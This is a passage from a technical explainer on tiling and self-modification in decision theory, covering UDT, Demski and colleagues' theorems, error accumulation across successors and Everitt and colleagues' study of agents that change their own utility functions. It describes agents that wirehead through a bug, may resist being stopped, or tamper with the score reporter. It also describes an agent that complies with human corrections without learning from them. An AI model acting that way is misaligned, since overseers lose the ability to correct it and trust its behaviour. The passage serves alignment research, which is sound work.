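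Dai made the change because UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent in the button game assigns probability q to pressing green on the other occasion and thinks this does not depend on its present choice. Pressing green is worth 10q and pressing red is worth 5(1 − q), so the agent presses red if q is below one third. An agent that expects to press red both times will do so and get $5. UDT 1.1 compares the four possible policies and presses green both times. UDT 1.0 would also choose green if the experimenter made the two occasions indistinguishable, because one choice would then determine both presses.

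The two choices need not both take place. In a variant from *Updateless Decision Theory*, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and lets the agent choose between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. UDT 1.1 takes the $20, but UDT 1.0 may take the $10 because it expects that it would have done the same after the other result.

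### Conditioning instead of intervening

These theorems don't use causal graphs. The agent evaluates a response by conditioning on giving it, as in evidential decision theory. Demski and colleagues chose this approach to stay close to the spirit of UDT, which avoids causal notions.

One advantage of conditioning over intervening is that the agent needs to know less. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateless agent that conditions needs only a model of how variables are correlated, provided that its own decision rule is one of them. An updateless agent that intervenes must also know what would happen if its rule were changed. In principle, a researcher could find this out by randomly assigning decision rules to agents and observing the results.

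Conditioning also accounts for how people respond to the agent's design, whereas the successor in Soares's theorem treats their response as fixed. In Newcomb's problem, a UDT agent's expectation for "I take both boxes" includes the probability that the opaque box is empty. This requires no causal path from the agent to the prediction. If someone made the prediction from a stolen copy of the agent's code, the agent's choice is still evidence about what the copy showed.

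The same feature can mislead the agent when its choice is evidence of something the choice does not influence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a manufacturer ships cautious programs mainly to dangerous sites. Caution adds 1 to utility at any site, and danger subtracts 10. An agent that has not yet worked out which program it is assigns danger a probability of 0.9 if the agent is cautious and 0.1 if the agent is bold. Conditioning gives caution a value of 1 − 9 = −8 and boldness a value of −1, so the agent prefers to be bold, although caution would be better at every site. An agent that could intervene in a correct causal graph would choose caution. MacDermott and colleagues note that philosophers doubt whether problems of this type are well defined.

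Conditioning also leaves an action's expected utility undefined if the agent is certain not to take it, a problem Soares avoided by using the do-operation. Demski and colleagues therefore need an agent that does not know its own policy, even though its prior and decision rule determine that policy.

Finally, whoever sets up the problem must keep events in order, which a causal graph would do automatically. The self-modifying actions must not include one that changes an earlier choice, two whose result depends on their order, or a chain that never ends, because the effective policy would then be ambiguous or not exist. Every modification is also certain to work, so nothing corresponds to Soares's condition (13), which accounts for the risk of a failed installation. Demski and colleagues are not convinced that this is the best approach.

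### Policy Fairness and Theorem 1

An environment could punish agents simply for leaving themselves unmodified. A tiling theorem therefore has to assume that the environment is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it chooses and not on how it thinks. A fair environment can punish an agent for walking east, because the agent could have walked somewhere else, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

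Demski and colleagues call their first version Policy Fairness. It requires any two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. A collector who pays extra for machines with real solder violates it. Policy Fairness also excludes an ordinary reason for self-modification, saving effort. A machine that stores an answer behaves like one that recomputes it each time, but it may use less electricity.

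Theorem 1 states that, given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. In the proof, any self-modifying policy π_m has an effective policy, eff(π_m), that gives the same responses without self-modification. Because eff(π_m) contains no self-modifying actions, it is its own effective policy. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility, so the agent gains no expected utility by choosing π_m over eff(π_m).

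The paper describes this theorem as unsatisfying. A single calculation settles every response in advance, so no decisions remain to be made later and no parent has to trust a successor. This is another form of backwards induction. No real machine could do the calculation, either. For the earlier field with 20 sensors, the number of possible policies has more than 315,000 digits. UDT 1.0 is a better subject for a theorem about Vingean reflection because it has to compare only two actions for the one observation it has made, and it remains uncertain about its other responses.

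### Theorem 2 and the charge of circularity

UDT 1.0 does not tile without further assumptions. In the button game, an agent that expects to press red twice would choose to press green and hard-wire a second green press. Theorem 2 excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. It requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then the agent, considering each observation separately, rates that policy's response at least as highly as its own.

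For contradiction, we assume that UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one at some observation o, so its policy π prescribes a self-modifying action there.

1. By Policy Fairness, eff(π) is exactly as good overall as π.
2. By Policy Coordination, the agent must therefore rate the response that eff(π) gives to o at least as highly as the response that π gives.
3. The response that eff(π) gives is an ordinary action, so the agent does not strictly prefer the self-modifying one after all.

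Demski and colleagues object that the coordination assumption plays "too large a role". In the button game, an agent that presses green and solders is certain to press green the second time, while one that only pretends to solder will have to choose again. Whether pretending is as good as soldering depends on whether the agent trusts its second choice, but Policy Coordination requires the agent to rate the two equally. It thus assumes that the agent believes its own decisions are good without giving it a reason to believe so, an assumption Demski and colleagues describe as bold and unjustifiable.

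### Theorem 3 step by step

The third theorem has the same conclusion for UDT 1.0 but requires the agent to reason about how its later self will choose. Suppose the experimenter now pays $6 for pressing green the first time and $4 for pressing it the second time, whatever the agent does on the other occasion.

| | Second press green | Second press red |
|---|---|---|
| First press green | 10 | 6 |
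| First press red | 4 | 0 |

Let o be the first occasion and o′ the second, and let V(a, a′) be the agent's expected utility given that it responds to o with a and to o′ with a′. The table lists the values of V for this game. Let m be a self-modifying action at o, and let m̂ be its look-alike. The aim is to show that m is worth no more than the best ordinary action at o.

1. Limited Self-Modification requires m to force exactly one response, f, at one other observation, o′, and f must not be self-modifying. Fine-Grained Fairness then requires soldering in f to be worth the same as pretending to solder when the agent was going to respond with f anyway:

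   E[u | π(o) = m] = V(m̂, f).

   If m is to press green and solder in a second green, both sides are 10.

2. The look-alike m̂ is an ordinary action and f is one of the possible responses to o′. So V(m̂, f) cannot exceed the largest value in the table, max V(a, a′). This step needs no assumption.

3. Let J be the description "the second response in the best pair". Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to expect as much from acting on this description as from the best pair itself:

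   max V(a, a′) ≤ max_a E[u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = J].

On the left, the agent considers particular responses, such as "green". On the right, it supposes only that its second response will fit the description, without having worked out which response that is.

4. Let K be the description "the response to o′ that has the highest expected utility when considered alone". Action Coordination requires the agent to be certain that J and K pick out the same response. The right side of the last line therefore equals

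   max_a E[u | π(o) = a and π(o′) = K].

5. Knowledge of Decision Procedure requires the agent to be certain that its response to o′ will be K. This is simply what UDT 1.0 does, so a condition that says so adds nothing and can be dropped. What remains is max_a E[u | π(o) = a], the value of the best ordinary action.

The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary one. The proof relies on the agent's confidence in its later choice only at step 3, because steps 4 and 5 use equalities. The printed proof uses older names for two assumptions, calling Faith in Joint Argmax "Generalized Faith in Argmax" and Action Coordination "Weak Action Coordination".

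Several of these assumptions serve the same purposes as Soares's conditions. Knowledge of Decision Procedure replaces condition (2), which the parent established by reading the successor's code. Fine-Grained Fairness includes the certainty of success that condition (5) required. Faith in Joint Argmax replaces the reflection schema, because it lets the parent infer how good the successor's choice will be from how the successor chooses. Action Coordination is new. Soares's successor had to evaluate its actions given what the parent had done, whereas a UDT 1.0 agent on its second press evaluates them by its prior and may be wrong about its first press.

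### Changing one entry

In the table above, green is better on each press whatever the agent does on the other. If the agent's belief about one press does not depend on what it supposes about the other, it picks green both times, and J and K are both green. Now suppose the experimenter also offers $8 for pressing red both times.

| | Second press green | Second press red |
|---|---|---|
| First press green | 10 | 6 |
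| First press red | 4 | 8 |

The best pair is still green and green, so J is still green. But K depends on what the agent expects itself to do. Suppose it gives each press only a 10 percent chance of being green.

- First press: green is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and red is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6.
- Second press: green is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, and red is worth 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8.

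The agent presses red twice and gets $8. On the second press K is red, which differs from J, so Action Coordination fails. The agent is also right to want the soldering iron, because pressing green and soldering in a second green is worth 10, while the best ordinary first press is worth 7.6.

The failure depends on both the beliefs and the payments. An agent that gives each press a 90 percent chance of being green picks green both times even with the extra prize, and J and K agree. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, does not cover this agent because it assumes that learning one response never changes which other response is best. In the altered table, learning that the first press was red makes red the best second press, however confident the agent was of pressing green. The newer assumption concerns only the best pair, which is one reason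 to prefer it.

### Knowing how good an unknown move will be

Faith in Joint Argmax can fail even in the first table, where coordination is no problem. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure its second press will be green. Pressing green first is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Pressing green and soldering in a second green is worth 10, so the agent strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent knows the rule it will use to choose, and that rule would choose correctly, but it prefers the modification because it is slightly unsure what the rule will produce.

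Demski and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms. Their assumption is stronger than the reasonable one that an agent knows, in the abstract, that taking the best action achieves the best value. The agent may not know which action it will take, but its estimate of that action's value must be exactly right or too high. They compare this to "knowing how good your next move in chess will be" before knowing the move, and say it almost violates the principle that a parent need not predict its successor.

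Because the expectations in the theorem are the agent's own beliefs, and the assumption includes the words "or too high", an agent can satisfy it even if it overrates its later choices. Such an agent will leave itself unmodified even when a modification would help.

For an agent with coherent probabilities, Faith in Joint Argmax requires even more than the paper states. By Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that its response to o′ will be J, so the value of an ordinary action a in step 3 is E[u | π(o) = a]. This is an average of the entries in row a of the table, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each second response is. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the average in some row to equal the largest entry in the whole table, which is possible only if all the weight falls on entries with that value. Given its best first action, the agent must therefore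 be certain that its second response will be one of those with the highest value. In the first table, it must be certain that the second press will be green, which means it has predicted its successor's choice.

A coherent agent that meets all the assumptions already knows which response it will give, unless several are tied for best by its present estimates. A chess player, for example, might not know which of several moves she will play if they all seem certain to win. This uncertainty does no harm, but it is limited to the cases in which the choice matters least.

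The argument for Theorem 3 is Vingean in form. From step 3 onwards, the parent refers to the successor's response only by description, much as Soares's parent refers to the successor's actions only inside "for every". It uses its knowledge of the decision rule without having to run the rule on o′. Theorem 1 has no such step, and Theorem 2 assumes the trust outright. To show that Theorem 3 also applies to a parent that really doesn't know its successor's choice, one would have to find agents that can doubt the results of their own calculations and still satisfy the assumptions.

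Demski and colleagues have agents of this kind in mind. J and K are descriptions that contain expectations, and they appear inside another expectation, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The 2013 system of Christiano and his co-authors allows this but is not practical to compute. Logical inductors avoid that problem, but a UDT agent acts on its prior, and an inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything because it has not yet done much computation. A commitment based on those beliefs would be close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want the agent to treat the results of its own reasoning as it treats practice tosses of a coin, acting as if it had updated whenever that benefits it. They offer conjectures about how to achieve this, but no theorem.

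They also regard Limited Self-Modification as a severe restriction. An agent that can force only one response at a time cannot replace its decision rule or build a successor that builds further successors. They expect a better proof could relax this limit considerably, but not remove it for an agent that learns from experience. If a modification permanently changes infinitely many responses, the agent will never finish observing its consequences, so it can never learn whether the change was good.

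Because Faith in Joint Argmax is a strong assumption, a sequel, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes it. The sequel allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by some amount and shows that the agent's preference for modifying itself is at most that amount. The agent that is 90 percent sure of its second press undervalues its later choice by 0.4 and prefers modifying itself by the same amount.

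## What happens when the successor's probabilities or calculations differ

Condition (2) of Soares's theorem, on how the successor picks its actions, is idealized in two ways. It requires the successor's proofs to be about the parent's expectations, E_oa, and it assumes those expectations are exact, whereas a real machine usually has only estimates.

Using exact expected utilities is less of a problem in Fallenstein and Soares's setup because the agent needs only a definition of expected utility. The definition can be short even when the calculation would take centuries, and a proof may need to show only that one action does at least as well as another in every possible case.

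The agent still has to find the proof. If each action does better in some cases, the proof has to establish how much weight those cases carry, which can require most of the calculation the proof was meant to avoid. The definition also fixes the world model, so the parent's argument does not cover a successor that has learned its probabilities from its own data.

### How much harm an error of ε can do

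Suppose that the successor instead estimates the expected utility of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. For a given observation o′, let V(a′) be the parent's conditional expected utility for a′ and let W(a′) be the successor's estimate. Assume that the two differ by at most ε for every action. If the successor chooses b and the parent would have chosen c, then

V(b) ≥ W(b) − ε ≥ W(c) − ε ≥ V(c) − 2ε.

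The middle step holds because the successor prefers b, and the other two because the estimates are close. The factor of 2 appears because the successor may overrate b by ε and underrate c by ε. Averaging over observations with the parent's probabilities leaves the bound unchanged, so the parent expects to lose at most 2ε compared with the best policy. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) proves the same bound for agents that act over many steps.

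A similar argument works for a successor with a fallback. If the successor takes any action that it estimates to be at least as good as its fallback, it can do worse than the fallback by up to 2ε, so the parent needs condition (3), which compares the two fallbacks, to hold with a margin of 2ε. If the successor instead departs from its fallback only when it estimates a gain of at least 2ε, the parent never expects it to do worse than the fallback, but it misses small improvements.

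In the field with an accurate sensor, irrigating is better by 8 on dry soil and leaving the water off is better by 7 on wet soil. A choice can change only if 2ε is at least as large as the gap, so ε must be at least 4 on dry soil and 3.5 on wet soil.

| Largest error ε | Value that the bound guarantees | Worst value that can occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
| 3.5 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
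| 4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

At ε = 3.5, the successor may value both actions on wet soil at 4.5 and choose the worse one. At smaller ε, its errors cause no loss of expected utility, so the bound is far above the actual loss.

Errors can accumulate over generations. If each successor's estimates are within ε of its parent's, the nth successor's estimates are guaranteed only to be within nε of the original agent's, and the loss can be as large as 2nε. In the field example with ε = 0.5, the first six successors are certain to choose correctly, but the seventh may irrigate wet soil.

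### A successor that knows more

The bound depends on how far the parent and successor disagree, not on which of them is right. Suppose the successor has no sensor but has learned to recognize wet soil from the colour of the leaves, and the parent knows nothing about leaves. On wet soil the successor values irrigating at 1 and leaving the water off at 8, so it correctly leaves the water off. The parent still values these actions at 7.3 and 3.8. The largest disagreement is 6.3, so the bound allows a loss of twice that, 12.6, which is more than the difference between the best and worst outcomes in the field.

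If the parent's graph included leaf colour as part of O′, the parent would condition on it too and the disagreement would disappear. The difficulty arises when the successor's advantage comes from evidence or methods missing from the parent's model.

The earlier controller that had not read the drought forecast shows the opposite case. When its sensor reads "wet", it gives dry soil a probability of 0.21, while the parent, who has read the forecast, gives it 0.68. The controller undervalues irrigating by 4.3 and overvalues leaving the water off by 2.8. Its choice is 3.2 worse by the parent's better-informed estimate. Any limit on ε that allows an improvement with a disagreement of 6.3 therefore also allows this mistake, where the disagreement is only 4.3.

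To approve the successor that can read leaves, the parent needs a belief about where the successor's probabilities come from. Philosophers have a principle for this, called Reflection, which the epistemology paper *Evidence* writes in roughly this form:

P(p | Q(p) = t) = t.

P is the probability supported by one's own evidence, and Q is the probability supported by some body of evidence at least as informative. Someone who learns that the second body of evidence makes it 70 percent likely that a plane is safe should be 70 percent confident that it is. A parent that treated the successor's probability of dry soil this way would endorse the successor's choice, however much that probability differed from the parent's own.

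But Reflection is inconsistent with any doubt about what one's own evidence supports, a result that *Evidence* derives from a 1997 theorem by Dov Samet. Suppose a person's evidence supports one of two sets of probabilities, and the person is unsure which. Let q be the statement that the evidence supports the first set, and suppose the first set gives q a probability of 0.6 while the second gives it a different probability. If the person learns that the evidence supports q to degree 0.6, they can infer that q is true and should become certain of it, but Reflection requires a confidence of 0.6. A parent that has not finished its own calculations has much the same kind of doubt, so it cannot simply adopt Reflection.

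### How small errors can grow through self-modification

Tom Everitt and co-authors proved in 2016 that the ability to modify itself does not harm an agent that maximizes perfectly and judges the future by its present utility function. Tětek and colleagues studied what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect.

In Tětek and colleagues' model, the agent chooses two things at each step: what to do in the world, and which policy to use at the next step. It receives a utility between 0 and 1 per step. Each step of delay multiplies utility's value by a discount factor γ, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. They make the fairness assumption that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utility depends on self-modification as such. They measure the loss at step t by comparing what the agent will get from then on with what it could have got, without discounting back to the start.

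| Imperfection | Largest loss at step t | Examples, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor optimization: the first policy's total value is within ε of the best | ε/γ^(t−1), but never more than 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.01 at step 1, 1.5 at step 501, 100 by step 918 |
| Wrong utility function, by at most ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 2 |
| Wrong beliefs about the next observation, by at most ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.001: 18; ε = 0.01: 99.5 |
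| Discount factor γ lower than the correct one, γ∗ | about (2γ∗^k − 1)/(1 − γ∗), where γ^k = 1/2 | γ = 0.9, γ∗ = 0.99: 87 |

The printed version of the last formula has the wrong sign in its exponent.

Only the loss from poor optimization grows with time, and it grows exponentially. A loss of δ at step t is worth γ^(t−1) × δ at the start. Since the first agent can overlook at most ε, δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). For example, an agent may adopt a chain of policies that all act perfectly until some distant step and then do the worst possible thing forever. The first agent loses less than ε by its own estimate if that step is distant enough. Heavier discounting brings the collapse sooner. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, everything may be lost by step 67.

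This matters if the designers introduced discounting only because long-term planning was too hard to compute, since the people alive at step 918 will still want the original utility. Someone who really cares that little about the distant future would not mind. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that actual agents may do better. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human corrects it.

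The loophole exists because the first agent has to be nearly optimal only in total discounted value, measured from the start. If every later policy also had to be within ε of optimal from its own step onwards, the loss at each step would be at most ε. A tiling rule would have to preserve this requirement from one generation to the next.

An agent with wrong beliefs or a wrong utility function does not deteriorate in this way, because it picks the best successor by its own mistaken standard and the successor applies the same standard. The result therefore still assumes that the agent and its successor share a world model, but that model need not be correct. If each new version made fresh errors, the errors could accumulate as they did in the field.

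A constant loss can also be large. Tětek and colleagues describe a world in which an agent receives no more utility after a single bad observation. One action never leads to that observation, and another leads to it with probability 2ε at each step. The agent believes that both actions carry a risk of ε, so it has no reason to avoid the dangerous one. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, always choosing the dangerous action yields an expected utility of about 33 out of a possible 100.

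### Modifications that raise utility and spoil learning

The discussion so far has taken ε as given, but a successor that learns from data can keep ε small only if its learning method works, and it may decide to change that method. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) analyses agents that modify their own learning. It covers changes to the update rule, the set of available prediction rules, the architecture, the underlying machine and the procedure for approving changes.

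Their main tool is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of prediction rules is, defined as the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. In one of their examples, a learner labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d changes sign at most d times, which gives a VC dimension of d + 1. With ten examples and degree nine, some polynomial will fit the labels whatever they are, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the label of an eleventh number.

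The agent makes a modification when it can prove that this will immediately raise its utility, which it computes from limited evidence. For example, it might raise the degree by one whenever that improves the score. Wang and colleagues treat all the prediction rules the agent could reach this way as one set. They prove that some fixed number of examples guarantees that a learner can find a nearly best rule in this set, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the set has a finite VC dimension. If the degree can rise without limit, the VC dimension is infinite. The agent could still learn at each stage with enough data, but no single number of examples is enough for all stages.

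They also prove that an agent can approve modifications of this kind without end, each with a valid proof that utility will rise. But the utility function in this proof includes an explicit bonus for flexibility, so it is not surprising that the agent keeps adding more. Wang and colleagues point out that agents without the bonus can also reach an infinite VC dimension unless something caps it, but they do not show that such agents will.

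All of this is consistent with Soares's theorem. His U covers everything that follows an action, including the harm from learning badly later, so a true target theorem already accounts for that harm. An agent that replaces U with its score on recent data loses this protection.

Wang and colleagues propose a safeguard with two tests, which they call Two-Gate. The agent may accept a modification only if

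- the error rate on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε_V + τ, and
- the new prediction rules belong to a set, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε_V is the largest likely difference between a rule's measured and true error rates, and τ is a margin the designers choose. As in the earlier bound, the factor of 2 appears because the old rule's true error rate may be lower than measured and the new rule's may be higher. With high probability, each accepted modification lowers the true error rate by at least τ. If the error rate starts at 30 percent and cannot go below 10 percent, a τ of 2 percentage points allows at most ten modifications.

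However, the first test rejects many real improvements. Up to a constant factor, ε_V is the square root of (K + log(1/δ))/n, where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With K = 50, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ε_V is about 7 percentage points. A modification would then have to lower the measured error rate by about 17 percentage points to pass.

The agent must also leave the tests unchanged, or change them only in ways that keep the cap on flexibility. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this starts a regress, because whatever protects the tests must itself be protected, and they do not claim to solve it. Their results assume that the data are independent draws from one unchanging source, which excludes an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

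*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human oversight. Human corrections are also a limited set of training examples, so an agent that has become too flexible for its data might comply with every correction without learning anything general from them.

### An error that vanishes on average

Demski and colleagues' third theorem assumes Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires that the agent not undervalue its later choice at all. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* instead allows an error that shrinks as the agent learns. Its author is very probably Eduard Kapelko. The write-up is on the personal website of someone who introduces himself as Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics, and lists a paper on cyclic ablation among his projects. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, reports a study that matches this description.

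The agent in the write-up faces the same pair of decisions in every round and sees the reward each time. It learns by testing hypotheses, each of which recommends a pair of responses and promises a certain reward. Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer introduced agents of this type in 2023. Let E_t be the agent's estimate in round t. For a self-modifying action m at observation o, define

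D_t(m) = max(0, E_t[u | π(o) = m] − max_a E_t[u | π(o) = a]),

where a ranges over the ordinary actions at o. D_t(m) is the strength of the agent's preference for modifying itself. The main theorem states that its average over the first T rounds tends to zero:

(1/T) × Σ_{t≤T} D_t(m) → 0.

The proof follows the steps of the 2025 theorem, adding an error term at each step where the agent might miscalculate. The errors add up without multiplying, and according to the argument in the write-up, each vanishes on average.

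The average error can approach zero even if mistakes continue forever, as long as they become rare enough. An agent that made an error of 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have an average error of only 0.001 after a million rounds. A low average offers little protection if one of those rounds involves an irreversible modification. A parent about to build its first successor also has no earlier rounds to learn from.

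The theorem still assumes branch independence, which means that when the agent supposes it gives a particular response to one observation, its probabilities for its response to the other observation must not change. The write-up shows what can go wrong without this assumption.

| | Second response x | Second response y |
|---|---|---|
| First response b | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First response c | 0.8 | 0.1 |

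Response b is better in both columns. But if the agent is certain that it will follow b with y and c with x, it values b at 0.2 and c at 0.8, and chooses c. The agent that rejected caution because manufacturers ship cautious programs to dangerous sites made the same kind of error.

One way to drop branch independence is to require that the agent's actual first response be at least as good as every ordinary alternative, whatever the second response is. The agent can check this from its own estimates, but the guarantee then covers only policies that pass the check, and the best policy may fail it.

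The other way is exploration, in which the agent commits to trying every pair of ordinary responses infinitely often, but in a shrinking share of rounds. If each pair's average reward stays constant over time, the agent learns which pair is best, and the value of the pair it chooses approaches the best pair's value on average. By Fine-Grained Fairness, a self-modifying action is worth the same as some pair of ordinary responses, so it cannot be worth more than the best pair. The agent's average preference for modifying itself therefore tends to zero, whatever the entries in the table. The agent never has to try an actual self-modification, because it can try the equivalent pair of ordinary responses instead. An agent with only one round cannot use this method.

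### Gaps in the argument

The exploration result has the simplest argument and the fewest assumptions about the decision problem. The main theorem is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the available response with the highest true value at o is an ordinary one. This is already the desired conclusion, stated for true values instead of estimates, so the theorem follows almost immediately if the estimates approach the true values. The proof also relies on the agent learning the value of every relevant pair, but only the exploration version ensures that the agent keeps trying them all.

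Both versions depend on conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help. One is that the agent's expectation for the sum of two quantities equals the sum of its expectations for each. Another is that if the agent believes a general statement, it also believes its instances, even those too long for it to have considered. The write-up assumes without proof that such conditions make the agent's beliefs about its own choices behave properly.

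According to a further theorem, the write-up's condition on the agent's learning is necessary as well as sufficient. The proof of necessity fails because wrong estimates need not lead to wrong choices. An agent that overvalued every pair of responses by the same amount would violate the condition without ever preferring to modify itself. In the field, errors below 3.5 likewise did not change any choices.

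Even if all these gaps were filled, the parent and successor would still share a world model. In the write-up, a modification sets one response of an agent that keeps using the same logical inductor, so parent and successor have the same probabilities throughout. The write-up leaves open the case of a successor with its own inductor, and suggests that the parent might communicate with it, an idea from an unpublished manuscript by Demski. In notes posted under the name abramdemski in October 2025, Demski says that the idea came from a conversation with Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, and that his first sketch of a proof was wrong.

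## The assumption that utilities stay fixed

A successor can share its parent's probabilities and calculate without error but still serve its parent badly if it has a different utility function. Soares rules this out by using one utility function U in the target theorem and in conditions (2) and (3), so the successor must have "the same utility function as the parent". The three theorems of Demski and colleagues also use a single utility u for every decision.

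### A controller that rewards itself for saving water

Suppose the controller in the field has a free and accurate sensor, and its utility function U′ is the parent's plus a bonus of 9 whenever the water stays off.

| | Irrigate | Leave the water off |
|---|---|---|
| Dry soil, by U | 10 | 2 |
| Dry soil, by U′ | 10 | 11 |
| Wet soil, by U | 1 | 8 |
| Wet soil, by U′ | 1 | 17 |

The controller never irrigates. By its own standard this is worth 12.8, compared with 12.1 for following the sensor. The parent gets 3.8 instead of 9.4, a loss of 5.6.

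The controller's proofs may all be valid, and if its theory is sound, leaving the water off on dry soil is better by U′. But line (9) of the tiling proof requires the same inequality for U, which is false because 2 is less than 10. If the sensor costs 1, condition (3) still holds, because the controller's fallback of always irrigating is worth 6.3 and the parent's fallback of never irrigating is worth 3.8. A parent that overlooked the change of utility would therefore approve a machine worth 2.8.

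The two functions need not be identical. Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant leaves every comparison unchanged. In this field, a bonus of less than 8 has no effect either, because the controller still irrigates dry soil.

### Would an agent keep its utility function by choice?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system also pursue it. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of an agent that wants paperclips. If the agent stopped wanting them, there would be fewer, so the change is bad by its current preferences. The article adds that a less advanced agent may not understand which changes to its code would alter its goals.

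*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) tests the argument in a formal model. At each step t, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function u_{t+1} it will have at the next step. Utility per step lies between 0 and 1 and is discounted by a factor γ, as in Tětek and colleagues' later model. Performance is expected utility under the original function, u_1.

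Three kinds of agent differ in how they value a choice. Let h_t be the history through step t, π the policy under evaluation, and π_{t+1} the policy that will run after the modification.

- Hedonistic: E[u_{t+1}(h_t) + γ V^π(h_t)]
- Ignorant: E[u_t(h_t) + γ V_t^π(h_t)]
- Realistic: E[u_t(h_t) + γ V_t^{π_{t+1}}(h_t)]

V is the value of everything that follows, and the subscript t means that the agent keeps judging by u_t. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by whatever utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also scores by its present function but takes into account that a modified agent will act differently.

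Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To use invented numbers, suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.5 per step when it plays properly. After the change, it values all moves equally, and its careless play would average 0.1 by the original utility function.

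| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug. Everitt and colleagues prove that always switching to the constant function is optimal for such an agent in every environment. It may then care only about surviving to enjoy its imaginary success, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent is indifferent to using the bug, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent refuses, because the 1.4 consists of 0.5 for the present move and 0.9 for the careless play afterwards.

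Their main theorem covers the realistic agent. If the agent's first policy is optimal by u_1, every policy it later adopts also chooses optimal actions by u_1. The proof applies the same averaging argument to the agent's own future, one step at a time. If a possible next policy would act suboptimally after some observation, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the original, because that observation has positive probability and the new policy does no better than the original after any other. An optimal agent therefore does not adopt it.

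Bill Hibbard proved an earlier version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). His agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, because otherwise the change is not worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction and show that an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily is also safe. They also point out that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents, which have one optimal policy that leaves them unmodified and others that modify them.

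The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent optimizes exactly and knows what each modification would do to its later behaviour.
- Its beliefs give every possible observation a positive probability.
- The environment is fair, in that neither the observations nor the utility depends on the modifications themselves.
- Nobody else changes the agent's utility function.

The first assumption takes for granted that the agent can evaluate how each candidate policy would act, which a realistic agent has to do and Vingean reflection tries to do without. The guarantee also covers only histories the agent can reach by following its own choices. It does not stop the chess player from tampering with the program that reports the score, since this would change what the agent observes without changing its utility function.

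The agent can change its utility function as long as its actions remain optimal under the original one. In the field, a realistic parent could accept a controller with a water-saving bonus of 5, because that controller would act exactly as the parent wants.

Soares's parent has less reason to preserve U, because it only has to match its fallback. When the sensor is free, the controller with the bonus of 9 is worth 3.8, the same as the parent's fallback of never irrigating. If the parent can prove that this controller never irrigates, it can prove the target theorem directly and may build the controller, even though condition (2) fails. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively consistent if it approves successors like itself, and reflectively stable in some respect if it builds only successors like itself in that respect. Soares's theorem shows that his agents can approve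 successors with the same U, but not that they will build only such successors.

### From stable succession to expected utility

Everitt and colleagues start with an expected-utility maximizer and ask whether it keeps its goal. An undated forum post, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, argues in the other direction that an agent which reliably chooses successors who behave as it does must be maximizing expected utility.

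The post offers this as an alternative to money-pump arguments. Someone who prefers bread to apples, chocolate to bread and apples to chocolate might pay for a series of trades that ends with the original apple. But this is a mistake only if the person would rather have kept the money, and a traveller with circular preferences among three cities may enjoy paying to keep travelling between them. *There are no coherence theorems* raises a different objection to the usual case for expected utility, arguing that none of the theorems cited in support shows that agents who cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to choose dominated strategies, meaning plans that are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. The succession argument does not depend on dominated strategies or on money.

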